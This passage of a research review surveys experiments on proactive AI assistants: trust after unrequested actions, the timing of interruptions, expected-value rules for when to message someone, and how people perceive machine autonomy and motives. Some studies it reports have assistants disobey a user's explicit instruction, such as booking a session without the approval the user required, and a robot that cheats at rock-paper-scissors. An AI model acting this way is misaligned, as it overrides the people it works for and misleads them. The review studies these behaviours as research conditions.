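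Trust fell by an average of 1.86 points when an assistant that had followed the user's preference departed from it, and rose by 1.27 when the assistant returned to the preferred behavior. When the assistant complied, then overstepped or held back, then complied again, trust started at 4.43 and ended at 3.43, even though participants rated the final action as highly appropriate, at 4.71. One explained that there was "no guarantee it will not repeat the earlier behavior". This is reasonable, because trust concerns what the assistant will do next and not just how well it did this time.

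Assistants also lost trust by doing too little. One participant stopped trusting an assistant that kept asking for approval after the user had told it not to. But participants treated overstepping as the more serious fault when they had to choose between an assistant that followed the user's preference and one that did a more complete job. When the user required approval, participants chose an assistant that asked first but left out a detail over one that did the whole job without asking 68.3% of the time. When the user had delegated the job entirely, they chose an assistant that went ahead as instructed but left out a detail over one that got every detail right but asked first only 15.0% of the time.

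In the PPointAI experiment, by contrast, asking permission changed almost nothing. The results probably differ because PPointAI's user had never set a rule, whereas the language student had set one and repeated it. The outcomes were different too. An assistant that books a session against instructions gives its user reason to doubt that it can be controlled, but it does not suggest that the user is bad at their job. Asking permission may therefore protect trust when someone has told the assistant to ask, and still fail to make an unexpected offer of help less threatening.

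The survey may have exaggerated the fall in trust, because it reminded participants of their earlier rating before they gave the next one, which could have encouraged them to report a change. The experiment also tested disobedience more than initiative, since the assistant broke an explicit instruction. Still, it suggests that a first contact could harm trust even when its content is right. Language models would have been a poor substitute for the participants. When Oh and colleagues had them judge how much a user would trust various agents, the scores depended mostly on the quality of the work and little on whether the agent had kept to the user's preferred level.

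Designers might respond by starting cautiously. Zargham and colleagues report that users usually want a system to take little initiative at first and more as they get to know it. Harari and Amir propose that assistants begin with suggestions and let users opt into more, perhaps with separate settings for routine work and work they care about. They did not test these proposals, and a stranger who gets an email from someone else's agent cannot adjust its settings.

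### Advice against a choice already made

An unrequested message can also be a warning that the recipient is about to make a mistake. For *Reactance to Recommendations*, Fitzsimons and Lehmann (2004) ran four experiments with American students on how consumers respond to such advice. They expected it to provoke reactance.

In the first experiment, 130 students compared four granola bars. One of them, Formulation C, had the best taste score and a moderate number of calories, and students generally liked it. They then read a recommendation for or against one of the bars. When a health and fitness magazine recommended Formulation C, 70.6% chose it. When the magazine recommended against it, 92.9% chose it. The same advice from an unknown shopper in a taste test made no significant difference, with about 60% choosing the bar either way. The students apparently ignored the shopper but took the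 magazine seriously enough to defy it. These percentages come from groups of only about 16 people, but later experiments produced the same pattern under some conditions.

One condition was that the choice had to be real. In the second experiment, 95.0% of the students who thought they might receive the bar they chose picked Formulation C against the magazine's advice, compared with 44.4% of those who expected a randomly selected bar. The students who defied the advice in a real choice were the most confident that they had chosen correctly, although they were less satisfied with the experience and found it harder.

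The effect of advice also depended on personality. Fitzsimons and Lehmann gave 119 students a questionnaire with statements such as "Regulations trigger a sense of resistance in me". Among those who scored high, 79.3% chose the bar when advised against it, compared with 53.3% when advised to choose it. Among those who scored low, the shares were 35.7% and 62.5%. These opposite effects nearly canceled out, so the advice had no significant effect on average. Similarly, in a field study of emails from AI agents, if half the recipients cooperate more and half resist, it could look as if nobody cares when only the overall reply rate is measured.

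In a final experiment about cars, 92.0% of the more resistant students chose a car when an expert magazine advised against it, compared with 47.1% when the magazine recommended it. About half of the less resistant students chose it in both cases.

The experiments can't show whether students would have accepted the same advice if they had asked for it, because every recommendation was unrequested. Fitzsimons and Lehmann were interested in online recommendation software, but the advice they tested came from magazines and shoppers, in a paper booklet. A claim about mixed units in a dataset is also easier to check than a claim about which snack to prefer. A maintainer who opens the file and finds the error has less scope to reject the advice, except perhaps over when and how to fix it.

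### When the agent wants something for itself

ChatGPT offered to help with the worker's own presentation and CoCreator with the programmer's own feature, so participants in these experiments didn't have to ask whom the AI was working for. Harari and Amir measured self-threat and willingness to accept help, and Diebel and colleagues measured self-esteem and satisfaction, but neither team measured suspicion or perceived agency. Some participants may have wondered why ChatGPT wanted their data. This could explain part of the reluctance that self-threat doesn't, but the published results don't show whether it did.

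An agent with its own agenda will probably threaten people's sense of competence less than one that offers help. In the dataset example, the research group needs the maintainer to correct a file that it can't correct itself. Asking for this favor puts the maintainer in the stronger position, because the agent depends on their knowledge and permission, while an offer of help would put them in the weaker one. But the email also says that the maintainer made a mistake. The experiments on competence and identity suggest that this would most bother someone who takes pride in the dataset and hears about the error from a machine that found it in seconds. If the agent asked only what a column name meant, it would have the same agenda but imply much less about the maintainer's ability.

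Tying the timing to the task might reduce self-threat further. CoCreator wrote because it had detected that the programmer was slow, so the timing was itself a judgment of the person. The agent in the dataset example writes because a file failed its group's check, so the reason it gives the maintainer is about the file. This advantage could disappear if the email dwelt on the maintainer's part in the failure, for instance by pointing out that the error appeared in an update they made twenty minutes ago.

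Suspicion, by contrast, should be higher when an unknown agent contacts a maintainer than when a pop-up offers a worker help with slides. The worker can see what the pop-up is for, but the maintainer has to work out what the sender gains. Harari and Amir found that an unrequested offer was about equally threatening from ChatGPT and from a colleague. That finding is especially risky to apply here, because the colleague's motives are easy to guess and ChatGPT is a familiar product. If a human stranger and an unknown agent each asked for a correction, the difference in suspicion could be large even if the difference in self-threat stayed small.

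Ignoring a stranger's stated limits probably damages trust too, since the damage does not depend on whose aim the agent serves. A stranger has not given the agent instructions but may have published some. If the dataset's page asks people to report errors through a public tracker and the agent sends a private email instead, Oh and colleagues' results suggest that it will lose trust even if the error is real. A stranger may also be less forgiving than the users in those logs, who kept their assistants all week and so gave them a chance to recover some trust.

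It is less clear whether the finding on permission applies here. Ending the email with "Would you like me to send the details?" may do little for a maintainer's pride, as with PPointAI. But it could still reduce reactance by making refusal easy, or suspicion by showing that the agent will accept a refusal. Harari and Amir did not measure those reactions, so their experiment is not evidence against either effect.

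Researchers could test much of this by having an agent send maintainers the same error report with different reasons for sending it. In one version, the agent would write that it thought the maintainer would want to know, and in another that its operator's analysis depended on the column. If the reasoning here is right, the second version should cause less self-threat and more suspicion. These effects could cancel out, so maintainers might correct about as many files with either version.

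## Experiments on the timing of machine messages

Experiments on unrequested help vary who starts an exchange. In other experiments, the machine always starts it, and what varies is when. Nearly all of these time the message by what the recipient is doing, such as running a program or watching a video, whereas the agent in the dataset example writes when something happens in its own task. They can therefore show how much a badly timed message disrupts the recipient, but they show less about what the timing leads the recipient to believe about the sender.

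### What an interruption costs

*Measuring the after-effects of disruption on task performance* (2017) uses "interruption" to mean a switch between tasks whose timing the person can't control. Researchers measure its effects by how long people take to resume work, how many errors they make, and how annoyed or anxious they feel.

How much an interruption disrupts people depends heavily on when it comes. Bailey and Konstan (2006), in *On the need for attention-aware systems*, gave 50 people a series of short computer tasks, such as adding four-digit numbers or counting words in a table. From time to time a second task covered the screen, and they had to pick a title for a news story or decide whether to trade a stock. This second task appeared about halfway through a task for half of the participants and between tasks for the other half. Both groups did the same work overall, so only the timing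 differed.

People interrupted halfway through a task took 3% to 27% longer to complete it, depending on the type of task, not counting the time spent on the interruption. Interruptions between tasks caused no significant slowdown. The group interrupted halfway also made roughly two errors in every ten tasks, compared with one in the other group. They rated their annoyance at the interruptions 11.4 on a scale from 1 to 25, compared with 7.3 in the other group, and their anxiety rose about twice as much over the session.

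Bailey and Konstan took their explanation from the psychologists Miyata and Norman, who suggested in 1986 that people commit mental resources to a task and release them when it ends. By this account, a message that arrives between tasks displaces less and leaves no unfinished work to resume. Even between tasks, though, participants found an interruption more annoying after a hard task than after an easy one, and one of them wanted a break first.

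People who knew they might be interrupted at any moment made more errors throughout, not just in the interrupted tasks, possibly because they held some attention in reserve. An assistant that sometimes interrupts could therefore worsen people's work even during the hours when it stays silent.

Adamczyk and Bailey, in *If Not Now, When?* (2004), tested whether timing also changes what people think of the software. They had 25 people watch recordings of computer tasks and mark where one step ended and the next began. Sixteen people then edited documents, summarized film clips and searched for publications while full-screen news items interrupted them at a clear break, in the middle of a step, or at random. After each task, they answered "How respectful was the application of your task?" Their ratings were 43% higher when the news came at a break than when it came in the middle of a step. Timing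 had no significant effect on how long they took to return to work, although the software logged times only to the nearest second.

An experimenter watched a copy of each participant's screen and sent the news items by hand. Although the application itself had no respect for anyone, participants saw consideration when an item arrived at a well-chosen moment. The sample was small, and respect is a judgment about manners more than aims, but the result suggests that people draw conclusions about a program from its timing alone.

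According to *From Lab to Field* (Maleck and Gross, 2026), systems that manage interruptions automatically still follow the principle that messages disrupt people less when their mental load is low. An agent that times its emails by its own task does not follow this principle, since it has no information about how busy the maintainer is. Its email will arrive at a more or less random moment for the maintainer. That matters less for an email than for a full-screen window, because a maintainer who has turned notifications off can leave the email until a break. The moment could even be a good one if the email responds to a file the maintainer has just posted. They have finished a task and still remember what they changed, so a report within a minute or two might disrupt them less than one that arrives twenty minutes later, when they are busy with something else.

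### Programming assistants that speak first

Pu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Assistance or Disruption?*, applied the research on breaks to a programming assistant built on GPT-4. The assistant could message the programmer first when they ran the program, pasted several lines, finished a block of code, wrote a comment, kept some code selected, or did nothing for 30 seconds. Eighteen computer science students each completed one task with an assistant that only answered, one with an assistant that also messaged first, and one with a version that did both and showed what it was doing through a moving cursor and a status bubble.

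The assistant took the initiative 398 times. Participants engaged with 53% of these messages and edits, ignored or missed 35%, and found the other 12% disruptive enough to dismiss or undo. Engagement was higher after participants pasted a block of code (73%) or ran the program (67%). They responded poorly to help after a pause, because they were usually thinking hard when they stopped typing, whereas the team had treated 30 seconds without activity as a sign of low mental load. Code comments were also a poor cue for help, because some programmers write them as notes to themselves and do not expect a reply.

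These figures don't isolate the effect of timing, because each event produced a different kind of message. An offer to fix an error just after a failed run, for example, is useful for its content as well as its timing. The figures do show that software can easily miss that someone who has stopped typing is still thinking.

Pu and colleagues also asked whether the assistant felt more like a tool or a partner. On a scale from 1 to 7, with higher numbers meaning more like a tool, the version that only answered averaged 5.67. The version that wrote first averaged 4.17, and the one that also displayed its activity averaged 3.61. Of the timing experiments described here, this one comes closest to measuring perceived agency. Initiative may not fully explain the difference, because the two versions that wrote first could also change the code without being told to.

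*Need Help?* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) compared programming assistants that differed in how often they offered suggestions. Sixty-five students each programmed for 20 minutes with an ordinary chat assistant and 20 minutes with one of three proactive versions. The standard version made suggestions when the student paused for five seconds, waited at least 20 seconds between rounds of suggestions, and responded immediately to errors. Another version could also preview its changes in the student's code. A persistent version cut the wait between rounds to five seconds and showed five suggestions at a time instead of three.

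All three versions increased the share of tests that the students' code passed, by about 12% to 18%, but students liked some versions much more than others. Among the students who used each version, 90% preferred the standard version to ordinary chat, 80% preferred the version with previews, and only 47% preferred the persistent version, which some called "distracting" and "annoying". The persistent version still improved students' output by almost the same amount as the version with previews, so a company that tracked only output would have had little reason to change it.

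The persistent version also lacked some of the instructions that guided the other versions' suggestions, so the frequency of its suggestions may not be the only reason students disliked it. The gain in output is also uncertain, because the proactive assistants could see the student's code and the ordinary chat assistant couldn't. Seeing the code might have made the assistants more helpful regardless of who spoke first.

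Most students using Chen and colleagues' standard assistant welcomed suggestions after a five-second pause, while Pu and colleagues' participants disliked offers after 30 seconds. The form of the messages may explain the difference. Chen and colleagues' suggestions appeared as one-line summaries that students could leave closed, whereas Pu and colleagues' assistant sent a chat message offering help. *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (2026) describes writing assistants that respond to an event only when the context also meets more specific conditions.

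*Sensing What Surveys Miss* (2026) cites a two-week study of 18 people by Liu and colleagues. Users accepted identical suggestions three times as often when they felt the moment was appropriate, such as after they had expressed frustration, as when they felt it was not. But the users themselves judged the timing, and they may have found a suggestion well timed because they welcomed it.

### A car that speaks at once or waits

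*When2Talk* (Hamid, Li and Liang, 2026) is the experiment closest to task-tied timing. It used a virtual-reality headset to put 41 people, aged 19 to 30, in the passenger seat of a simulated self-driving car. Under one policy, the car announced every event immediately. Under the other, it spoke immediately, waited 20 seconds or said nothing, depending on how much the event mattered and what the passenger was doing. The researchers fixed these choices in advance and used the same recording for any event that the car announced under both policies.

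Each passenger experienced six kinds of event under both policies. During the rides they watched the road, did a phone counting task that had regular breaks, or watched a video on the phone. After each event they gave ratings from 1 to 7. The first number in each pair below comes from the immediate policy and the second from the selective one.

| Event (priority) | Passenger's activity | Selective policy | Appropriate | Interrupting | Trust |
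|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing (high) | Watching the road | Silent | 4.66, 4.46 | 3.68, 1.49 | 5.29, 4.63 |
| Emergency vehicle (high) | Phone task with breaks | At once | 6.05, 6.07 | 1.90, 2.46 | 5.88, 5.56 |
| Blocked drop-off point (high) | Video | 20 seconds later | 4.05, 5.00 | 4.34, 2.51 | 4.73, 5.00 |
| Work zone (low) | Watching the road | Silent | 4.37, 4.61 | 3.90, 1.63 | 5.05, 4.71 |
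| Later arrival time (low) | Phone task with breaks | 20 seconds later | 4.17, 5.20 | 4.02, 2.56 | 4.44, 4.88 |
| Mild slowdown (low) | Video | Silent | 3.68, 5.20 | 4.39, 2.20 | 4.29, 4.98 |

Passengers felt much less interrupted under the selective policy (2.14 against 3.71) and rated it somewhat more appropriate (5.09 against 4.50). They also found it less useful, mainly because silence gave them no information. Across both policies, passengers rated trust higher for high-priority events than for low-priority ones (5.18 against 4.72). Passengers who were watching a video felt the most interrupted. However, each combination of priority and activity had only one event, so these patterns may partly reflect the particular events.

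The two delayed messages give the cleanest test of timing, because passengers heard the same words either at once or 20 seconds later. The delay reduced the sense of interruption by about 1.5 to 2 points and made the message seem about 1 point more appropriate. It did not significantly change how useful the message seemed or how much passengers trusted the car's decision about when to speak.

Both policies handled the emergency vehicle identically, yet passengers found the message slightly more interrupting under the selective one. This could be chance, or passengers may be more startled by a voice that rarely speaks.

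Average trust in the car's decisions to speak or stay silent was nearly identical under the immediate policy (4.95) and the selective one (4.96; p = 0.959). After completing all the rides under a policy, passengers also rated their confidence in the car, its reliability and its trustworthiness. These ratings averaged 5.08 under the selective policy and 4.66 under the immediate one, but this difference was not significant either (p = 0.177). The experiment was too small to rule out modest effects, and its results for the first measure are compatible with a true difference of nearly half a point in either direction.

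Passengers also disagreed about the policies, and their opposite reactions nearly canceled each other out to produce the tie, as in the experiments on unwanted advice. The more passengers had trusted self-driving cars before the experiment, the higher they rated their trust in the selective policy relative to the immediate one, with a correlation of 0.72. The correlation was 0.79 for the events where the car stayed silent and 0.59 for those where it waited. It was not significant for the emergency vehicle, where the policies were identical.

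Passengers' comments help explain the split. For a wary passenger, each announcement is evidence that the car is working. One passenger wanted to hear about the emergency vehicle because the message "confirms that the car noticed the event too", while another did not want the car to describe things visible through the windshield.

Hamid and colleagues' immediate policy resembles task-tied timing, since the car spoke in response to something that happened while it was driving. But the car's task was to carry the passenger, so its messages served the person who heard them. This difference could reverse the effect of baseline trust. A wary passenger wants more messages because their safety depends on the car, whereas a wary maintainer would probably want fewer from an unknown agent because they don't depend on it.

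### When a message is worth sending

The designers of these assistants wanted to find the best moment for the user. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Horvitz worked out a general rule that a program should act only when acting has a higher expected value for the user than doing nothing. His example was LookOut, which read whatever email its user had opened, estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something, and could bring up the calendar unasked.

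Let *p* be the probability that the user wants help. The benefit is how much better off the user is if the program provides help that they want, and the cost is how much worse off they are if it acts when they don't want help. Acting is worthwhile when

*p* × benefit > (1 − *p*) × cost,

which is the same as

*p* > cost / (cost + benefit).

If wanted help does 1 unit of good and unwanted help does 3 units of harm, the program should act only if the probability that the user wants help is above 3 / (3 + 1), or 75%.

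Timing matters mostly because it changes how much harm an unwanted action does. Horvitz pointed out that the harm is greater when the user is deeply focused on something else, which raises the threshold. If the harm in the example rose from 3 to 9, the program would have to be 90% sure that the user wanted help. A user in a hurry may lose more by not getting help, which lowers the threshold. LookOut also waited longer before offering help with long emails, because users spent more time reading those before they turned to the calendar.

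The program could also ask first. A question usually bothers an uninterested user less than an unwanted action, but it is worth slightly less to someone who wants the job done. If an unwanted question does 1 unit of harm and a wanted one brings 0.8 units of benefit, the program should stay silent when the probability that the user wants the job done is below about 0.56, ask between 0.56 and 0.91, and act above that. Harari and Amir found that an offer of help was about as threatening as help delivered unasked, which suggests that designers may underestimate how much a question bothers people.

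Horvitz counted value only for the user. An agent with its own agenda also counts what its operator gains, and the following extension of the rule to that case is not part of Horvitz's paper. If the sender gains something whether or not the recipient wants the message, and gives that gain the same weight as the recipient's benefits and costs, it will write when

*p* > (cost − gain) / (cost + benefit).

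With a gain of 2, the threshold falls from 0.75 to (3 − 2) / (3 + 1), or 0.25. A message that the recipient has an even chance of wanting leaves the recipient worse off by 1 on average, since half of 1 minus half of 3 is −1. The sender still sends it, because the gain of 2 outweighs that loss. The sender also sends every other message with a probability between 0.25 and 0.75, although the recipient would on average be better off without it. If the gain were more than 3, the sender would write to everyone.

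This sender is fairly considerate, since it gives full weight to the burden on the recipient. A sender that ignored that burden would write for almost any gain, because sending an email is nearly free.

The agent in the dataset example has a better case for writing, because its operator gains only if the error is real and the maintainer corrects it. When the sender gains only from messages the recipient wants, the gain adds to the benefit, and the threshold is 3 / (3 + 1 + 2), or 0.5. The agenda still lowers the threshold, but by half as much. Recipients therefore have a practical reason to ask how a sender profits, since an operator that gains from every email has much less reason to be selective than one that gains only from useful emails.

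The best moment for the sender may also differ from the best moment for the recipient. Bailey and Konstan's participants completed the second task about 15% faster when it interrupted other work, perhaps because they were hurrying back to what they had been doing, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. A sender that needs a careful answer should wait for a break, but one that wants a quick click on "approve" might do better by interrupting.

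### What the timing reveals about the sender

The maintainer sees only the email and when it arrived, not these calculations. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much a careful reader could learn from the arrival time alone. The numbers here are illustrative.

Before considering the time, the maintainer thinks there is a 10% chance that the email comes from an agent with a specific reason to write about this file. The other 90% goes to bulk senders, which write to maintainers in general. An agent with a specific reason has a 0.5 chance of writing within an hour of the update. A bulk sender has a 0.01 chance, which is about right for an email sent at a random time over four days. The probability of a specific reason, given that the email came within the hour, is then

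(0.10 × 0.5) / (0.10 × 0.5 + 0.90 × 0.01) = 0.05 / 0.059 ≈ 0.85.

The time of arrival raises the probability from 10% to about 85%. Covariation theory describes a similar inference without the arithmetic, since the email seems to depend on the update. However, the result depends on the starting probability. A maintainer who receives so much junk that they start at 1% would end at only about 34%.

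The inference also assumes that bulk senders don't watch for updates. If they all did, and so also had a 0.5 chance of writing within the hour, the probability would be 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.45), which is 10% again, and the maintainer would learn nothing from the timing. Even if only one bulk sender in ten watched for updates, the probability would fall to about 48%. Software can easily monitor a public page, so timing is likely to become weaker evidence if many agents begin to write soon after people post publicly.

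The 85% figure is only the probability that something about this file prompted the email. The email could still be a pretext, and the column may not mix two units.

### Explaining "why now"

An agent could also explain why it is sending a message at that moment, and the experiments offer some indirect evidence that this would help. One passenger in Hamid and colleagues' study cared less about the total amount of speech than about "whether each message feels justified". Their paper also cites earlier research in which people understood and trusted a car more when it explained why it was acting than when it only described the action. Those explanations concerned the car's driving, though, not why it spoke when it did.

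Pu and colleagues tried explaining the assistant's activity visually, with a cursor and status bubble. Eight of their 18 participants said that these made them more aware of what the assistant was doing, and the team concluded that the two features, together with conversations attached to particular lines of code, reduced disruption. The ratings support this only weakly, since the drop in average disruption from 4.61 to 3.78 out of 7 was not significant (p = 0.131). Some participants also found the display itself distracting. An explanation in words can also do harm if it reflects badly on the recipient, as CoCreator's remark about the programmer's slowness may have done.

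Zargham and colleagues suggest, as a proposal for research, that trust in proactive systems may depend on whether a system can justify its actions. None of the experiments described here compares the same message with and without a reason for its timing. None isolates timing tied to the agent's own task, and none tests such timing in a message that serves an aim other than the recipient's.

A stated reason has the same weakness as prompt timing, because a bulk sender can copy it. Anyone can write "Our check failed when you posted the new file." A link to the failed check would be better evidence, if the maintainer was willing to click a stranger's link.

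Researchers could send maintainers the same error report at the same interval after an update, changing only the sentence that explains its timing. Some maintainers would read that a failed check had prompted the email, others would read that the agent sends reports on a fixed schedule, and the rest would get no explanation. Because the delay would be the same for everyone, differences in suspicion or perceived agency would have to come from the explanation. The effect of the delay needs a separate experiment, since a maintainer who hears about an error after a week may have forgotten how it got into the file.

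## Experiments on when a machine seems to have aims of its own

A well-timed email may lead a maintainer to think that the agent wants something. To study the effects of such a belief, some researchers tell people directly that a machine has aims of its own, for example by saying that it chooses its own goals. Others have machines behave in ways that might suggest this.

### An assistant that sets its own goals

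Stories about AI often combine two ideas, that a machine governs itself (autonomy) and that it can feel (sentience). In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) tried to separate them. In three pilot studies, 374 US adults defined the two words, ranked the capacities that belong to each, or tested draft descriptions. They associated autonomy with independence, decision-making and control, and sentience with feeling, awareness and consciousness. They listed free will under both.

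Four preregistered experiments followed, in which a total of 2,702 people read about Corion, an imaginary assistant that does calculations, solves problems and looks up information. In the first experiment, half of the 254 participants read that Corion acts independently and "can turn themselves on at any time". In their version, Corion switched on when a breeze cooled the room, dropped its calculations and spent a long time reading about wind and heat. The other half read that Corion can never turn itself on, and that it stayed off until someone needed a calculation. Everyone then read about a workday on which Corion took the blame for a mistake and had to work overtime.

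The autonomous version raised ratings of Corion's autonomy from 12 to 75 out of 100. It had a much smaller effect on perceived threat, which participants rated from 1 to 7 by how much they agreed with statements, for example that AI may harm future generations. Average threat was about half a point higher in the autonomous group, a difference of 0.28 standard deviations (Cohen's *d*). If one participant were drawn at random from each group, the one who had read about the autonomous Corion would give the higher threat rating about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the description had no effect.

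The second experiment, with 256 people, varied sentience. In the sentient version, the same breeze gave Corion intense pleasure. Perceived threat rose by a similar amount (*d* = 0.32). These participants also rated Corion as far more autonomous (*d* = 1.64), although they had read only about its senses and feelings. They may have found the implied autonomy threatening. The third and fourth experiments, with 741 and 1,451 people, described Corion as autonomous, sentient, both or neither. With both traits specified, only autonomy raised perceived threat.

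In the table, "n.s." means not statistically significant. The last two columns show the share of variation (partial eta squared) that each trait explained in the third and fourth experiments.

| Outcome | Autonomy, first experiment (*d*) | Sentience, second experiment (*d*) | Autonomy, third and fourth | Sentience, third and fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mind perception | 1.47 | 2.14 | 14%, 11% | 61%, 49% |
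| Threat from AI | 0.28 | 0.32 | 1%, 0.3% | n.s., n.s. |
| AI deserves good treatment | 0.44 | 0.24 (n.s.) | 1%, 2% | 4%, 2% |
| Fairness applies to AI | 0.33 | 0.26 | n.s., 1% | 2%, 2% |
| Support for banning advanced AI | n.s. | 0.30 | n.s., n.s. | 1% (less support), n.s. |

Describing Corion as autonomous increased perceived threat in all three experiments that varied autonomy, but the effect shrank. Converted to the scale of the first experiment, it was roughly 0.24 in the third and 0.11 in the fourth, the largest experiment. The fourth also dropped the labels "autonomy" and "sentience" from the descriptions, so those words may have caused some of the earlier effect. Describing Corion as autonomous never increased support for banning advanced AI.

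Sentience consistently had the larger effect on mind perception, meaning how much thought and feeling people attributed to Corion. It also had a larger effect on moral consideration, which covers good treatment and fairness, but that difference was much smaller and appeared only when the experiments varied both traits. When Pauketat and colleagues pooled all the outcomes, the average effect was 0.90 for sentience and 0.70 for autonomy. These averages include the very large effects on whether participants had taken in the description, but sentience still had the larger average effect when those were excluded.

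### Agency and experience

Most research on mind perception follows a 2007 study by Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner, which distinguished two dimensions of mind, "agency" (planning and acting) and "experience" (sensing and feeling). In *Mind in the Machine* (2018), Lefkeli, Akgun and colleagues list self-control, morality, memory, recognizing emotions, planning, communication and thought under agency. Under experience, they list hunger, fear, pain, pleasure, rage, desire, personality, consciousness, pride, embarrassment and joy.

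Researchers ask people to rate how much of each capacity a machine has, then average the ratings for each dimension. When Banks and Li did this with visitors to fairs, shops and a museum, AI in general scored 4.24 out of 7 for agency and 2.31 for experience.

The word "agency" is misleading here, because people can give a machine a high score without thinking it has a plan of its own. Desire, which is closer to having an agenda, counts toward experience. A maintainer who thought an agent badly wanted clean data might therefore give it the same agency score as any other chatbot. Pauketat and colleagues' autonomy ratings come closer to measuring whether people think a machine has its own aims, because they included whether Corion could "decide their own goals".

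The mind perception score averaged ratings of thinking and feeling, and it correlated strongly with ratings of sentience (0.84 to 0.89). A description full of feelings was therefore bound to raise the score, so the larger effect of sentience on "mind" is partly a result of the scale including feeling.

People may also credit machines with so much agency from the start that their ratings are hard to change. Lefkeli and colleagues had a small robot called Cozmo give 49 students advice on choosing clothes and spotting discounts, and varied how much agency and experience it displayed. Students' agency ratings did not differ significantly between the versions. Many already had high expectations of a robot's agency (6.65 out of 10) and low expectations of its experience (3.29). People who now use software agents every day probably expect even more agency, so a well-timed email would have less room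 to raise their ratings.

### Machines that surprise people

According to Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo's theory, people see more of a mind in a machine they can't predict. Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues tested this in several ways in *Making Sense by Making Sentient* (2010). In one experiment, 32 people read about 30 gadgets, half of them described as predictable and half as unpredictable. One was Clocky, a furry alarm clock. In the predictable version, the owner could program it to either run away or jump on them when they pressed snooze. In the unpredictable version, the owner couldn't choose which it did.

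Participants rated how much each gadget had a mind of its own, intentions, free will, consciousness and emotions. Unpredictable gadgets averaged 2.02 out of 7 and predictable ones 1.69. Participants also rated the unpredictable gadgets as less attractive and less efficient, so they did not just rate these gadgets higher on everything.

In another experiment, 55 museum visitors typed yes-or-no questions to a computer version of the robot Asimo, which answered at random. Visitors who got five yeses and five noes rated its mind 1.87 out of 5, compared with 1.57 for those who got eight yeses and 1.26 for those who got eight noes. Only the largest of these gaps was statistically significant on its own. All three groups liked Asimo about equally.

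Needing to predict what a machine will do can lead people to see more of a mind in it, as finding it unpredictable can. Sixty-three people watched videos of a robot doing things like clearing dishes, and some of them earned a dollar each time they correctly predicted what it would do next. Those who made predictions rated the robot's mind at 2.20 out of 7, compared with 1.65 among the others. A maintainer wondering whether an agent will write again is in a similar position, and may see more purpose in its email than someone who can delete it and forget it.

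These results support the prediction that surprising, unexplained contact makes a machine seem more purposeful, though the effects on ratings were modest. They are weaker evidence about what happens once the agent explains itself. People rated the unpredictable gadgets as less controllable than the predictable ones (2.85 out of 7, compared with 5.11), so either the unpredictability or the lack of control could have made the gadgets seem to have minds. An agent that explains its timing becomes easier to predict, but the maintainer still can't control it. If the lack of control matters more, an explanation might do little to reduce the impression that the agent has a mind.

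### A robot that cheats

Clocky and Asimo seemed to have minds because their behavior was hard to understand. A machine can also seem purposeful because its behavior looks like a way to get something. In 2010, Short, Hart, Vu and Scassellati had a humanoid robot, Nico, play 20 rounds of rock-paper-scissors with each participant. Hart's course slides, *Autonomous Intelligent Robotics*, describe three versions. In one, Nico played fairly. In another, it declared itself the winner of three rounds it had lost or tied. In the third, it also changed its hand to the winning symbol when it made those false claims.

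Participants took the false announcements for a malfunction. When Nico changed its hand, they thought it was cheating, attributed more agency to it and became more engaged in the game. They rated both versions as less fair and honest than the fair version, so unfairness alone does not explain the difference in perceived agency. A faulty camera could produce a wrong announcement, but swapping paper for scissors after seeing the other player's hand looks like an attempt to win.

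Like the changed hand, the dataset email responds to something the maintainer has just done and serves a goal. An email about a file the maintainer has never handled would be more like the false announcement, and the maintainer would probably blame a bug. But Nico's goal was to beat its opponent, and people may be especially alert to being cheated. In *Perceived Agency of a Social Norm Violating Robot* (2020), a robot playing the same game with 80 people cheated, cursed, insulted the player or merely stretched its hand. All three kinds of bad behavior upset people, but only cheating made them talk to the robot more. An agent that politely asks for a correction may not provoke the same reaction.

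A member of the team was secretly controlling the robot, Nico, so the intent behind the cheating was that person's. The aim behind an agent's email may likewise belong to its operator.

### A motive supplied in advance

People may also hear about a machine's motives before they use it. In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness* (Pataranutaporn, Liu and colleagues, 2023), 310 people tried a mental health chatbot and decided whether they would recommend it to a friend. Beforehand, some read that the chatbot had no motives, some that it cared about them, and some that it had malicious intentions and would try to deceive them. Each group was split between the same two chatbots. In total, 160 people used one that ran on GPT-3, an early large language model, and 150 used a version of ELIZA, a rule-based program from the 1960s.

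With GPT-3, agreement that the chatbot was trustworthy averaged 5.13 out of 7 among people told it cared, 4.59 among those told it had no motives, and 3.81 among those told it was manipulative. With ELIZA, all three averages were close to 2. Being told about a motive apparently affected trust only when the program was good enough for people to believe it might have one.

Many people rejected the warning that the chatbot was manipulative. According to MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, only 44% of those who read the warning believed it, while 88% of those who read that the chatbot cared believed that description. Liu suggested that the warning prompted people to form their own opinion. Among GPT-3 users, what people had read about the chatbot's motives made no significant difference to how helpful they found it. Similarly, a maintainer could doubt an agent's motives and still find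 its error report useful.

Participants who decided for themselves that the GPT-3 chatbot was manipulative rated its trustworthiness at 2.38, well below the 3.81 from those who had merely received the warning. It is unclear whether suspecting manipulation lowered trust, because a bad conversation could have caused both the suspicion and the distrust.

This experiment comes closest to testing how a chatbot's own agenda affects trust, but it did not include a chatbot with a harmless agenda, such as collecting conversations for research. The malicious chatbot had an agenda and also meant to deceive people, so the fall in trust could come entirely from the threat of deception. If so, an agent that openly says what its operator wants might lose very little trust.

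Banks and Li used the same method to test the effect of telling people that an AI has a mind. Their 46 participants read either that Jackie, a companion on the app Replika, had a "deep mind and emotion" or that it had neither, then talked with it for 15 minutes. Those told that Jackie had a mind thought it more capable of companionship based on feeling connected and in step with each other (p = 0.04), but not significantly more capable of inspiring or improving them (p = 0.57).

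The first result counts against the view that social habits alone drive people's reactions, and the second is compatible with it. The study is too small to settle the question, and its descriptions may not have changed what people believed about Jackie. After the conversation, 12 of the 23 people who had read that Jackie had a mind chose a label that implied one. About 9 would have done so if the description had no effect, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.07).

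### From a described machine to one that writes

Corion did not contact the participants, and a description of its autonomy is a weak substitute for an email from it. The description included starting interactions, but also independence, inner goals and self-direction, so the experiments can't show whether the idea of being approached contributed to the threat participants felt.

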